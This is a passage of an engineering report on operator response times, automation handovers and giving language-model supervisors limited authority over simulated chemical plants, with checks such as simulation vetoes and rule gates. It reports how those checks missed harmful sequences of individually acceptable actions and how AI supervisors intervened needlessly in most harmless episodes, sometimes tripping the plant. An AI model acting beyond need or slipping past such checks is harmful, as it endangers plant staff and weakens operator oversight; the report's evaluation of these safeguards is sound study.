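*Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, also uses a period of about 30 minutes, during which the safety systems should keep the plant within safe limits without anyone having to start, adjust or stop them. ONR has consulted on a new edition of the principles underlying this guidance, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), so designers should check for changes.

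In British practice, the operator's time runs from when the instruments first indicate a need for protection, which may be long after the fault began. In the slow case, the vessel's high-level alarm sounds after two and a half hours, leaving the operator only the last 30 minutes of the three hours available.

The current American standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), covers how to calculate, validate and document the time that a manual action requires. An early edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set tests for deciding whether an operator could perform an action or whether the plant needed automatic protection or a redesign. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, quotes a warning from another earlier edition that its intervals were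 design minimums and not a basis for the times in procedures or training. An operator who understands a fault five minutes into a 30-minute interval shouldn't wait for the interval to end before acting.

The process industry's figures are shorter and less official. According to *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, companies typically require at least 10 to 15 minutes for a response from the control room. This is a convention that companies write into their own procedures, not a legal limit or proof that 15 minutes is enough. The vessel's slow case easily meets both the nuclear and process-industry figures. The fast case fails the nuclear one and only just reaches the top of the process-industry range, although the illustrative operator would need nearly twice that long.

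Having more time to respond doesn't guarantee credit as a protection layer either. A protection layer is a safeguard that should work even if the others fail. In a worked example from the Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, operators have more than 60 minutes to switch storage tanks after a low-level alarm. The analysts still call this response only a possible protection layer, which depends on the operator acting quickly enough, and recommend putting it in a troubleshooting guide. They give no credit for the ordinary level alarm because it is part of what could cause the problem. The Process Improvement Institute (2011) also points out that operators are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds, so a trial in which they have nothing else to do will underestimate their response time.

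In a presentation, HSE (2016) is equally strict about independence. It does not count an operator as an independent layer if they rely on the control system's own sensor or have other demands on their time. The operator of the vessel with the false gauge would therefore get no credit, even with three hours, if that gauge were their only source of information.

Even with enough time and independent information, operators make mistakes. HSE typically assumes a one-in-ten chance that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action when needed. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems if a company claims that an alarm and the operator's response reduce a risk more than tenfold.

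Designers should also test whether different crews can meet the deadline. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires manual actions during a fire to be both feasible and reliable. If one good crew finishes with ten seconds to spare, the action is feasible, but most crews might still fail.

### Why automation hands over at the worst moment

Many automatic systems disconnect only when they can no longer cope. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, argue that this can return control to the pilot at the worst possible time. By then the automation may have moved the controls as far as they will go, leaving the pilot little room to act. Because it has also been compensating for the fault, the pilot may not have noticed the problem developing.

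With the vessel's slowly growing leak, for example, a controller that hands over when the outlet valve is fully shut does so just as the level starts to fall, when the valve can no longer help.

The operator's first attempts at manual control may also be poor. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. A skilled operator who has only monitored for years may control the process like a beginner. When it swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the last adjustment.

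de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, describe an experiment in which people practised keeping a model aircraft level and pointing straight ahead. After a break of one to two years, they did worse during their first 15 minutes than they had at the end of practice. In the vessel's fast case, those 15 minutes would be the whole emergency.

Operators and automation can avoid a sudden handover by sharing control from the start, as a driver and a lane-keeping system do. De Winter and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether sharing control was better than trading it, but eventually agreed that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones. Their conclusion is weak evidence about control rooms because their debate was about cars and they found few experiments that compared the two approaches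 directly.

### Timing the alert by remaining capacity

Capacity for manoeuvre is the part of an actuator's range that is still unused. If u is how far the actuator has moved from its normal position, and u_max is the furthest it can move, the remaining capacity is

1 − |u| ÷ u_max.

In the leak example, the outlet normally passes 30 cubic metres an hour, so the controller can reduce the flow by at most 30. After five hours it has reduced the flow by 10, which leaves 1 − 10 ÷ 30 = 67% of its capacity. The remaining capacity falls to 33% after 10 hours and zero after 15.

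Eraslan and colleagues tested whether this quantity could help to time a handover. Their rule triggers when the capacity's rate of change differs from its normal average by more than three standard deviations, rather than when the capacity is nearly gone.

Fifteen people, including one professional pilot, used a joystick and a computer screen. An autopilot kept a marker on a moving target until the simulated aircraft suddenly became slower to respond. A sound then told the participants to take over, either immediately, after 1.1 seconds, when the capacity rule triggered, or after 5.5 seconds. The researchers measured the tracking error over the rest of each three-minute run. They measured disruption by comparing the error in the 10 seconds before the fault with that in the 10 seconds after it.

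| Severe fault | Tracking error | Disruption at transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | 478 | Not applicable |
| Late alert | 383 | 216 |
| Immediate alert | 354 | 82 |
| Alert timed by remaining capacity | 348 | 26 |

Taking over clearly helped, since even with the late alert the error was much smaller than when the autopilot stayed in control. The timing of the alert had less effect on tracking. The averages for the three alerts have standard errors of 14 to 16, so the difference between 354 and 348 is negligible. The late alert seemed to do worse than the others, but the evidence is not conclusive.

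The differences in disruption are much clearer, but they don't come from the transfer alone. With the late alert, participants took control 6.6 seconds after the fault, so the autopilot's poor control takes up most of the 10 seconds measured. That delay can't explain why the immediate alert did worse than the capacity-based one, because participants took control sooner with the immediate alert. Eraslan and colleagues conclude that an instant takeover may not be necessary, but the experiment doesn't show why waiting a second would help.

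With a milder fault, the capacity-based alert again had the lowest tracking error, at 217, compared with 236 for the immediate alert and 259 for the late one. But only three people took part, and the differences were within the uncertainty. The late alert had a slightly better disruption score, at 196, than the capacity-based alert (203) and the immediate alert (209). Timing the handover by capacity therefore had no clear advantage.

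The participants responded to a sound and didn't have to watch the capacity themselves. The experiment therefore provides evidence about when to alert people, but little about whether they would notice the change unaided. It also shows that unused capacity is not a goal in itself. The autopilot alone kept the most capacity in reserve but had the largest error, because it didn't use its controls effectively.

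A process plant would need a different trigger, because the vessel's leak uses up less than 7 percentage points of capacity an hour and the valve's ordinary movements could easily hide such a slow change. The designer could add an alert at 50% capacity, which the leak would reach after seven and a half hours. Another alert could sound when the valve is on course to reach its limit before a slow crew could finish diagnosing the leak.

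### Correcting the automation's model

A person who knows something the automation doesn't can also pass it on and leave the automation in control. In the second arrangement described by Eraslan and colleagues, an autopilot flies a simulated F-16 fighter whose control surfaces lose most of their effect. The pilot gives the autopilot an estimate of how much effect the surfaces still have, which the autopilot uses to recalculate how strongly to move them. The pilot also supplies a number, μ, that sets how firmly the autopilot should stay away from the limits of its controls.

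Suppose a control surface can move 3 units and the autopilot treats the last quarter of the range, above 2.25, as a reserve. If it wants to use 2.85 units, the actual command will be

(2.85 + μ × 2.25) ÷ (1 + μ).

With μ = 0, the command stays at 2.85, leaving 5% of the capacity. With μ = 1 it falls to 2.55, leaving 15%, and with μ = 5 it falls to 2.35, leaving about 22%. The autopilot also relaxes its target, so the aircraft follows the original flight path less closely. The pilot has to balance this loss against keeping some control in reserve for the next fault.

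Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because people may not notice a gradual decline in performance. The F-16 display partly addresses this concern by showing how far the autopilot has relaxed its target and how much capacity remains.

Ten people from the first experiment tried this arrangement. Two successive faults reduced the control surfaces to 20% and then 15% of their normal effect. The table shows how much the altitude error increased after the first fault, in the paper's units.

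| Arrangement | Increase in altitude error |
|---|---|
| Person sets μ, and the autopilot receives a damage estimate | 0.0036 |
| Person sets μ, with no damage estimate | 0.0051 |
| Similar autopilot with μ fixed at 50 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive autopilot without μ | 0.51 |
| Autopilot with a conventional optimal controller | 160.8 |

The simulator, rather than the participants, supplied the damage estimate, with a deliberate error of 0.2. The researchers then produced the second row by rerunning the participants' settings of μ without the estimate. The result therefore shows that the estimate is useful to the autopilot, but not that a person can provide it under pressure.

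Even this rough estimate helped, which is encouraging. An estimate of 0.4 would be twice the true value of 0.2, but still much closer to it than the 1 that the autopilot assumes when nothing is wrong.

The comparison with the fixed setting is less convincing. Participants could only choose μ from 1 to 20, while the fixed autopilot used 50, so a better fixed value might have narrowed the gap. The researchers had also taught participants the best setting for each single fault and used colours to show how severe each fault was, so a program with the same information might have chosen μ just as well.

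Eraslan and colleagues tested correcting the autopilot and taking over from it in separate experiments, with different aircraft models, faults and measures, so we can't tell from the scores which is better. The choice has to depend on what is wrong with the automation.

Correcting the model is the better choice when the automation controls the plant well apart from one wrong value, the operator has good evidence for the right value, and there is time to enter it. Suppose the vessel's outlet valve can normally pass 60 cubic metres an hour, and 20 are entering. The controller opens the valve a third of the way to balance the flows. If dirt halves the valve's capacity, only 10 will leave. If the operator enters the new capacity of 30, the controller can open the valve to two-thirds immediately, without waiting for the level to rise. It can then keep making small adjustments faster and more steadily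 than the operator could.

The same correction can't help if the valve passes only a quarter of its normal flow. The controller would need to open it to 133%, so someone has to reduce the inflow.

It is better for an operator to take control than to adjust the model when no adjustable value represents the fault. At Moerdijk, for example, the missing element was a chemical reaction that everyone thought impossible. An operator should also take over if the automation has been given the wrong goal, its software is failing, or it can't exclude a faulty sensor. If the plant is too fast for a person to control, it needs an independent automatic shutdown.

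A wrong correction can make good automation dangerous. If the operator reported that a clear valve was half blocked, the controller would let out 40 cubic metres an hour while only 20 entered, and the level would fall by 4 m an hour. The system should limit how far an operator can change a value, show the predicted effect before applying the change, and make the change easy to undo. If the correction is right, the residual should soon shrink.

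### Making the switch

The display should show what the automation is doing and who has control of each function. Manual control should start from the valve's current position, because a sudden jump would add a disturbance to the one the operator is trying to understand.

Returning control to the automation needs the same care. Suppose the operator is holding the outlet at 30 cubic metres an hour to match the inflow, but the controller's last command was to shut it. If the controller resumes from that command, the outlet closes and the level rises by 6 m an hour. The controller should therefore start from the operator's valve position, and someone should confirm before the handover that it is no longer using the false gauge.

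### Signs that a handover is failing

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and automation both move the valve, or neither does | They have conflicting information about who has control | Assign control to one of them and display it |
| The level starts to swing after the operator takes over | The operator is overcorrecting, or the plant's response has changed | Make smaller changes and wait for each to take effect |
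| Remaining capacity keeps falling | The action isn't dealing with the cause | Reduce the load on the plant or use another valve |
| The residual stays large after a correction to the model | The correction is wrong or incomplete | Undo it and use an independent measurement |
| The operator's command would make sense in a different mode | The operator has lost track of the automation's mode | Show the active mode and the command's likely effect |
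| The operator opens many displays or procedures for a simple task | The operator doesn't have a clear picture of the plant | Ask a colleague to check the diagnosis |
| More than ten alarms sound in ten minutes | The operator can't deal with them all | Show the critical alarms first and take a cautious action |

The alarm figure comes from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), which gives it as an example of an alarm flood. The flood ends when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes.

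Operators' behaviour is harder to interpret. Amazu and colleagues suggest that opening unnecessary displays or acknowledging many alarms can indicate poor awareness of the plant. But in their hardest scenario, the group with prioritised alarms acknowledged more alarms and did better. A supervisor should therefore treat such behaviour as a reason to ask what the operator expects to happen next.

The designer also needs a fallback in case the operator can't find the cause. In the slow case, if the operator hasn't entered a diagnosis after one hour, the automation could make the small cut in the vessel's inflow, which leaves hours to spare whether the gauge is wrong or the vessel is leaking. In the fast case, the automation has to make its cut within the first few minutes, before asking the operator for a diagnosis.

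## Giving a reasoning AI limited authority over a plant

When the operator of the vessel runs out of time, the automation makes a small cut in the inflow. Someone has to plan that response in advance, and it doesn't help find the cause. A large reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, might be able to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and choose a suitable response. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this on a simulated chemical plant.

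### The Tennessee Eastman study

The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer model of an industrial plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare controllers. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripping column, with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs. The plant is unstable without control. It shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175°C, or if the reactor, separator or column gets too full or too empty.

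Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, started from a control strategy that N. L. Ricker published in 1996. The basic controller used Ricker's ordinary feedback loops but left switched off the composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and the override loops, which cut production as the plant approaches a limit. The reference controller had both of these protective components switched on. The AI worked above the basic controller and could switch on either one.

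Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. In five scenarios, the basic controller could handle the disturbance, so the right choice for the AI was not to intervene. In another five, the plant always tripped under the basic controller and never under the reference controller. In the last three, the plant had to change its product grade, a measure of the product's composition, by more than the basic controller could manage.

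The AI worked from a software-generated summary of the raw readings, which listed active alarms, recent trends, valves at the end of their range and unusually large residuals. The summary also gave the remaining margin to each safety limit, how long the plant would take to use it up, and a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted. The AI also received a description of the plant's instruments and loops, and a general procedure that put safety ahead of production. The AI had no training for the task and saw no worked examples.

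The software called the AI when a new alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times an episode. Each time, the AI had to pick one of twelve diagnoses and one action. It could change one of nine setpoints, switch on a protective component, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could also start one of four procedures that engineers had checked beforehand, such as cutting production by 25% in stages. It could not move a valve directly, because the interface had no command for that.

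A separate program checked each proposal and rejected setpoint changes that were too large, too frequent or outside the permitted range. For setpoint changes and component activations, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It vetoed the action if the simulated plant tripped only with the action, tripped more than six minutes sooner with it, or lost too much of its pressure or temperature margin. The AI could revise a rejected proposal once.

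Alhazmi tested four configurations, using models from three developers:

| Controller | Episodes without a trip | AI named the right cause at least once | AI cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controller | 24 of 39 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Reference controller | 39 of 39 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort (main configuration) | 39 of 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
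| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

The main configuration prevented all 15 trips that occurred under the basic controller. In one of those episodes, a disturbance changed the mix of reactants and the pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. The AI diagnosed the problem and switched on the composition trims, then cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under the basic controller it tripped after about six.

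The AI was more cautious than the reference controller. In the 15 dangerous episodes, its peak pressure averaged 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 kPa for the reference controller, but it fed the reactor about 19% less of one reactant. That reduction would matter at a plant whose income depends on throughput.

### What the diagnosis added

Alhazmi also wrote a fixed rule table based on ordinary alarm practice. It cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the protective components if alarms persisted and adjusted the relevant setpoint after a level alarm. Given the same summary, actions and checks as the AI, the table kept the plant within its limits equally well, so reasoning was unnecessary for safety in these scenarios. A plant manager could have got the same protection by leaving Ricker's two components switched on.

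The AI did much better at diagnosis, naming the cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table did so in 2. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the rule table is meant to respond to alarms, not diagnose their causes. The AI also got credit if any of its diagnoses during an episode was right, and its final diagnoses were less accurate. When its diagnoses differ, an operator still has to decide which one to believe.

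A correct diagnosis tells the maintenance crew what to repair, even when it isn't needed to prevent a trip. Diagnosis should matter most when the rules don't cover a fault, but this benchmark contained no dangerous fault that the rule table couldn't handle.

### Failures and needless interventions

Three of the 156 AI-supervised episodes ended in a trip, all because the stripping column became too full or too empty. In one, the reactant mix changed while the plant was running at high production. Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve and kept adjusting setpoints until the column overfilled. At high effort, with the same disturbance and noise, it identified the cause and cut production in stages while the trims took effect. This single pair of runs is weak evidence that more reasoning makes a plant safer.

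GLM-5.2 was in charge during the other two trips. In one, it treated a harmless fluctuation in the feed as several simultaneous faults, and its corrections drained the column. In the other, it correctly diagnosed a change in composition but then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and its later setpoint changes overfilled the column.

Across the four configurations, the AI intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required nothing. Only one of these interventions led to a trip, which sounds reassuring, but more than a third of the benchmark's episodes were dangerous. Most disturbances in a real plant are not. The AI prevented nearly all of the 60 trips in the dangerous episodes and caused one in the 60 harmless ones. At those rates, it would cause more trips than it prevented if fewer than about 1 disturbance in 60 was dangerous. If only 1 in 1,000 was dangerous,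 then for every trip prevented it would cause about

999 ÷ 60 = 17.

One trip is too little evidence to establish a rate. The main configuration caused none, but it faced only 15 harmless episodes. An AI with a 10% chance of tripping the plant in each harmless episode would still have a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of getting through 15 without a trip. Before giving an AI this authority, a plant's engineers should test it on hundreds of ordinary disturbances, which are easy to simulate.

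### What the checks can catch

Alhazmi reran the main configuration without the simulation veto, then without any checks at all. The AI avoided a trip in all 39 episodes both times, so the original result didn't depend on the checks rejecting bad proposals until the AI produced a good one. In the original runs the checks had rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a fixed limit. These did no harm when the AI was free to carry them out as first proposed.

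The test doesn't show that the checks are unnecessary. The simulation veto had never blocked a proposal in the original runs, so removing it was unlikely to make a difference. The other configurations had between 10 and 27 proposals rejected, and Alhazmi did not rerun them without checks. Even the unchecked AI was limited to a restricted list of actions and could try them in the simulator before choosing.

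The checks also failed to stop the three trips. Each check covered only one action, and at least two of the trips developed through a series of actions that each looked acceptable. The simulator could also wrongly rate an action as safe, because the true disturbance was unknown and the simulation assumed that the latest estimate would continue.

The vessel with the false gauge shows how this can happen. Suppose 30 cubic metres enter each hour and 20 leave, and the real level is 5 m, but the gauge reads 3.95 m and is falling by 0.1 m an hour. The simulator infers a leak of 10.5 cubic metres an hour. If the AI proposes cutting the outflow to 17, the simulator predicts that the level will rise by

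(30 − 17 − 10.5) ÷ 5 = 0.5 m an hour

and reach about 7 m after six hours, well below the top. But there is no leak. The level will actually rise by 2.6 m an hour and the vessel will overflow in less than two hours, compared with two and a half if the AI had done nothing.

In Alhazmi's design, the AI tests its actions in the same simulator that the checking program uses to veto them. If the simulator is wrong, both can make the same error, like an operator and a controller that share a gauge. The check is therefore independent of the AI's reasoning but not of the plant model, although Alhazmi describes it as an independent layer of protection. A residual test that doesn't use the suspect measurement would be a more independent check.

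Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found other limits to checking by simulation. A language model proposed new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and a "gate" simulated each proposal for 30 minutes before allowing it. In six of ten runs, the AI drifted away from the product specification. The gate greatly reduced the worst errors but left the column stuck closer to the target, but still off it. Changing one line of the AI's instructions stopped the drift itself.

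The gate also blocked sensible proposals. Of its 590 interventions in one set of runs, 534 occurred where the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so even good operation left no margin. Engineers therefore need to choose the specification and the safety limits together.

In Rosenthal's comparison with model predictive control, the AI without the gate accumulated less than 40% of the conventional controller's error when moving the column to new targets far from its normal conditions. When it had to counter disturbances, its error was about ten times the conventional controller's. On this evidence, an AI might help choose new targets after conditions change, but conventional control should keep the column steady.

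#### Checks on weaker models

Checks matter more when the AI makes more bad proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared several kinds of check on a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without an AI, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with two small language models, which worked under slightly different rules about when to make decisions:

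| Check on the AI's proposals | GPT-5 nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the command is valid | 9 | 13 |
| Review by a second call to the same model | 11 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 12 |
| Fixed rules about evidence, hazards, procedures and authority | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 9 |

Asking the same model for a second opinion was worse than having no review. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the two calls may make related errors. The fixed rules required the AI to cite real readings, name the hazard and follow the written procedure. Besides blocking bad answers, they may have helped the smaller model reach a usable one, but the experiment didn't separate the two effects. With GPT-5 nano and two larger open models under the second set of decision rules, the plant stopped seven times without checks and five to eight times with them. Each combination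 ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

In one episode, an unchecked AI made a fault worse. A drum that collected liquid from the top of the column began to leak. The AI lowered the drum's target level, so the controller drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no AI was involved.

The simulation check had advantages it couldn't have on a real plant. Its simulator was an exact copy of the plant, faults included, and the plant's clock stopped while the AI and the checks were working. When the pump returning liquid to the column failed, the plant tripped in 6.9 minutes, or 414 seconds. Mistral 7B, one of the open models, averaged 405 seconds for each decision with the simulation check, so on a running plant it would have had nine seconds left to detect the fault and start the spare pump. Alhazmi also left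 out the AI's actual response time, but did allow three simulated minutes between a decision and its effect.

### A missing number

In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the target for the product grade dropped from 54 to 40 mol%. The AI took no action in any of the three runs, and the grade ended 13.6 mol% from its target. The summary included the remaining margin for every safety limit, but only the target and the measured value for the product grade. After Alhazmi added the difference between the two, the AI switched on the composition trims in all three runs, and the error fell to 0.2 mol%.

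The AI had both numbers from the start and only needed to subtract one from the other. The operator at Texas City also had the feed and outflow available but no display of the difference. The principle behind ecological displays seems to apply to an AI's inputs too. But the extra number fixed an omission that Alhazmi already knew about, so the fix isn't evidence that the rest of the summary was complete.

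Vyas and Mercangöz took six scenarios in which their AI had failed and gave it extra material, including an operating manual and descriptions of the control loops. The extra material did not consistently improve the results. In several trials, the AI kept proposing to return more liquid from the drum to the column while the drum was running dry.

Engineers can look for such gaps by removing items from the summary one at a time and repeating the test. They should also make some of the readings false. Alhazmi's scenarios included no sensor faults, so they can't show whether the AI would question a gauge. Vyas and Mercangöz included a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar too low, but the plant's protective trips used the true pressure, whereas trips in a real plant depend on sensors too.

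### Advisers and procedure agents in nuclear control rooms

Some nuclear researchers have kept AI systems under closer human authority. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a program that carries out written procedures by clicking through the control-room screens. It looks up each item in a map of the screens, finds the sequence of clicks that leads to it and operates the mouse. Operators can watch what the program does because it uses the same screens they do.

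On a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, AutoGraph was consistently faster than six graduate students. But all 29 steps in the test were checks of readings, such as whether a certain pressure was 13.86 MPa, and none involved moving a valve or changing the plant in any other way. The researchers compared speed but not accuracy, so the trial supports using the program to fetch information but provides little evidence about letting it operate equipment. They also built AutoGraph's map by hand, and someone would have to update it whenever the screens changed.

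The same group later designed an advisory system that estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake. In Xiao, Tong and colleagues' *NuHF-Claw* (2026), one program simulates how long the operator will need for a task, while a language model assesses conditions that could cause errors. If the combined risk is low, the system may help the operator find the right screen. If the risk is high, the system can only explain it and suggest an action, which the operator has to approve.

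Requiring an operator to approve the AI's suggestion keeps the decision with a person, but it does so when the system predicts that the person will be overloaded or mistaken. William Rouse's objection about overloaded people applies here, because such an operator might approve a suggestion without checking it. Whatever oversight the law requires, approval adds little protection unless the operator has time to judge the suggestion and an independent reading to check it against.

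The trial of NuHF-Claw was also very small. The paper says in one place that three graduate students took part and in another that six did. It reports that the system's predictions of task time and workload agreed with measurements and questionnaires, but it doesn't compare plant outcomes with and without the adviser. The language model's part of the risk assessment could take up to 150 seconds, which would be too long in some emergencies.

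### Trials on working plants

Companies have begun to use AI in working plants, although most of the published results concern energy use or early warnings. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Aramco and Yokogawa have given AI controllers direct authority over a unit that removes acid gases. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the controllers learned by trial and error on a simulator, and the companies then introduced them to the unit in stages, keeping the existing interlocks in place. In early results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and solvent and needed fewer manual interventions. The success of learned controllers on one unit doesn't show that a language model can diagnose unfamiliar faults.

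Honeywell's trial at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi is closer to Alhazmi's idea. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reported in January that the companies had completed a proof of concept in live production. The results indicated "potential" gains, including a 20% reduction in downtime. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the system as a product that makes recommendations and automated decisions. The announcement gives no figures for trips, wrong decisions or operator overrides, which a buyer would need to judge the system's safety.

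Elsewhere, people still make the decisions. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a system at a Texas refinery that forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. That would give operators useful extra time to respond, but the article doesn't include figures for missed events or false warnings.

At two Evonik sites in Germany and Belgium, AI models recommend operating conditions, and operators review the recommendations before adjusting the plant. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one process fell 6% after operators received a dashboard based on the models. This compares steam use before and after the dashboard was introduced, so other changes at the plant could have contributed.

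Existing regulatory guidance suggests how much safety credit such systems could receive. Alhazmi's AI wouldn't count as an independent layer of protection under the standard that Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies to operators, because its summary came from the same measurements that the basic controller used. Britain's nuclear regulator expects safety systems to protect a plant on their own for about 30 minutes. An AI could help avoid a shutdown during that time, but the plant shouldn't need it to stay safe. Both regulators wrote their guidance for human operators, so it doesn't settle how much routine authority an AI may have. Alhazmi makes no formal safety claim for the AI and leaves the plant's separate safety system in place.

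### Human operators and faults without a ready remedy

Alhazmi did not compare the AI with human operators, so the study can't show whether the AI would do better or worse than the people who now handle these faults. A fair trial would give experienced operators the same scenarios, summary, simulator and list of actions as the AI. Some crews should work alone and others with the AI, because even a good AI could make a crew worse if its members stop checking the plant for themselves. The trial should also last for months, because an AI that handles the difficult cases would take away even more of the practice Bainbridge thought operators were losing, and they would still have to step in when it failed.

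The study also left out faults for which the plant has no suitable protective component. Vyas and Mercangöz came closer to testing such faults with four scenarios in which the column lost most of its cooling. They searched the permitted actions and found no single one that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination might have worked. If not, the right response was to ask for help or shut the plant down in time.

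Alhazmi's scoring counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, and none of the AI-supervised episodes ended in one. The AI could also answer "unknown" when asked for the cause, but that answer was scored as wrong in every scenario. At Moerdijk, where everyone believed the dangerous reaction was impossible, "unknown" would have been a better answer than any familiar fault, and a good reason to stop heating the reactor.

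## Assigning responsibility for the outcome

An AI system that misdiagnoses a fault can't be held responsible for the damage, so a person or company has to be, even if someone else did more to cause it. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, cite the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. The trader was mainly at fault, but the bank had ignored a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned.

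Courts sometimes also need to know how much each party contributed to the harm. Under the tort doctrine of comparative responsibility, they divide the damages in proportion to these contributions. These are hard to determine when an operator and a controller have acted together.

### Responsibility without power

In a responsibility-authority double bind, a person is responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to control it. Suppose a company holds the operator of our vessel responsible for any overflow, but only a supervisor may order the inlet shut. If the supervisor can't be reached, the operator isn't allowed to shut the inlet but still has to answer for an overflow.

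An operator can also have full formal authority and still be powerless. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that the automation may be too opaque to supervise, or the operator's actions may rarely change the result. The operator with the false gauge could move every valve but, without flow meters, could not know which way to move them. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame people who had full authority but almost no time to use it.

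Before blaming an operator, investigators should ask whether a competent person with the same authority, information and time could have prevented the accident. If not, the company has to supply what was missing or make someone else responsible for that function.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, measures how much of a system's behaviour comes from the person alone. It uses entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Sheridan used to score beliefs:

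Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z).

Z is the action carried out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is the probability it gives to each possible state of the plant, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z when none of these Y values is known, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains when all of them are known. In the model, this remainder counts as the person's contribution, so the result runs from 0 (no unique human contribution) to 1 (full human responsibility).

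The formula is simpler when the automation recommends one of two actions and the operator makes the final choice. If Y is the recommendation and X is the operator's choice,

Resp = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X),

where H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about the pair. (Several of the later papers misprint H(Y) as H(X), which gives a wrong answer unless the two are equal.)

Suppose the automation recommends cutting the vessel's inflow half the time and leaving it alone the other half, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The operator follows either recommendation 90% of the time. The two ways of agreeing each have a probability of 0.45, and the two ways of disagreeing each have a probability of 0.05, so

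H(X, Y) = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.45) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.05) = 1.47 bits.

The operator also cuts the inflow half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit and the operator's responsibility is (1.47 − 1) ÷ 1 = 47%. Other operators would score as follows:

| How often the operator follows the recommendation | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Always | 0% |
| 99% of the time | 8% |
| 90% of the time | 47% |
| 75% of the time | 81% |
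| 50% of the time, ignoring what it is | 100% |

These scores measure how independent the operator's actions are, not how good they are. An operator who chose actions by tossing a coin would score 100%. One who always did the opposite of the recommendation would score 0%, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the action. An operator who never acted would have no score, since H(X) would be zero.

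### Ability and preferences

Douer and Meyer used the model to study a person and an automated classifier judging whether a detected object is a genuine target. Their example was an autonomous weapon, but an operator deciding whether to believe a leak alarm has a similar problem. Each has a detection sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average genuine case and the average harmless one. The calculation assumes that the person knows how good the classifier is and makes the best use of both sources of information.

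The person's responsibility then depends mainly on how sensitive the person is relative to the automation. It falls below 20% when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the automation is less than a third as sensitive, the person is almost fully responsible. If they are equally sensitive, the person's share is 60–80% when both are poor, because poor automation adds little information, and 40–60% when both are good.

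The person's share of responsibility can rise again when the operator and the manufacturer have different preferences. Suppose a manufacturer sets a leak alarm to sound at the slightest sign, while the operator also has to avoid needless shutdowns. A rational operator will rely on that alarm less, even if it detects leaks better than the operator. In the model, when the automation was three times as sensitive, the person's share was under 10% if both required similar evidence before acting. It rose to 40–50% when their thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten.

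An operator can have final authority and still add almost nothing to the decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading.

### Calculated and perceived responsibility

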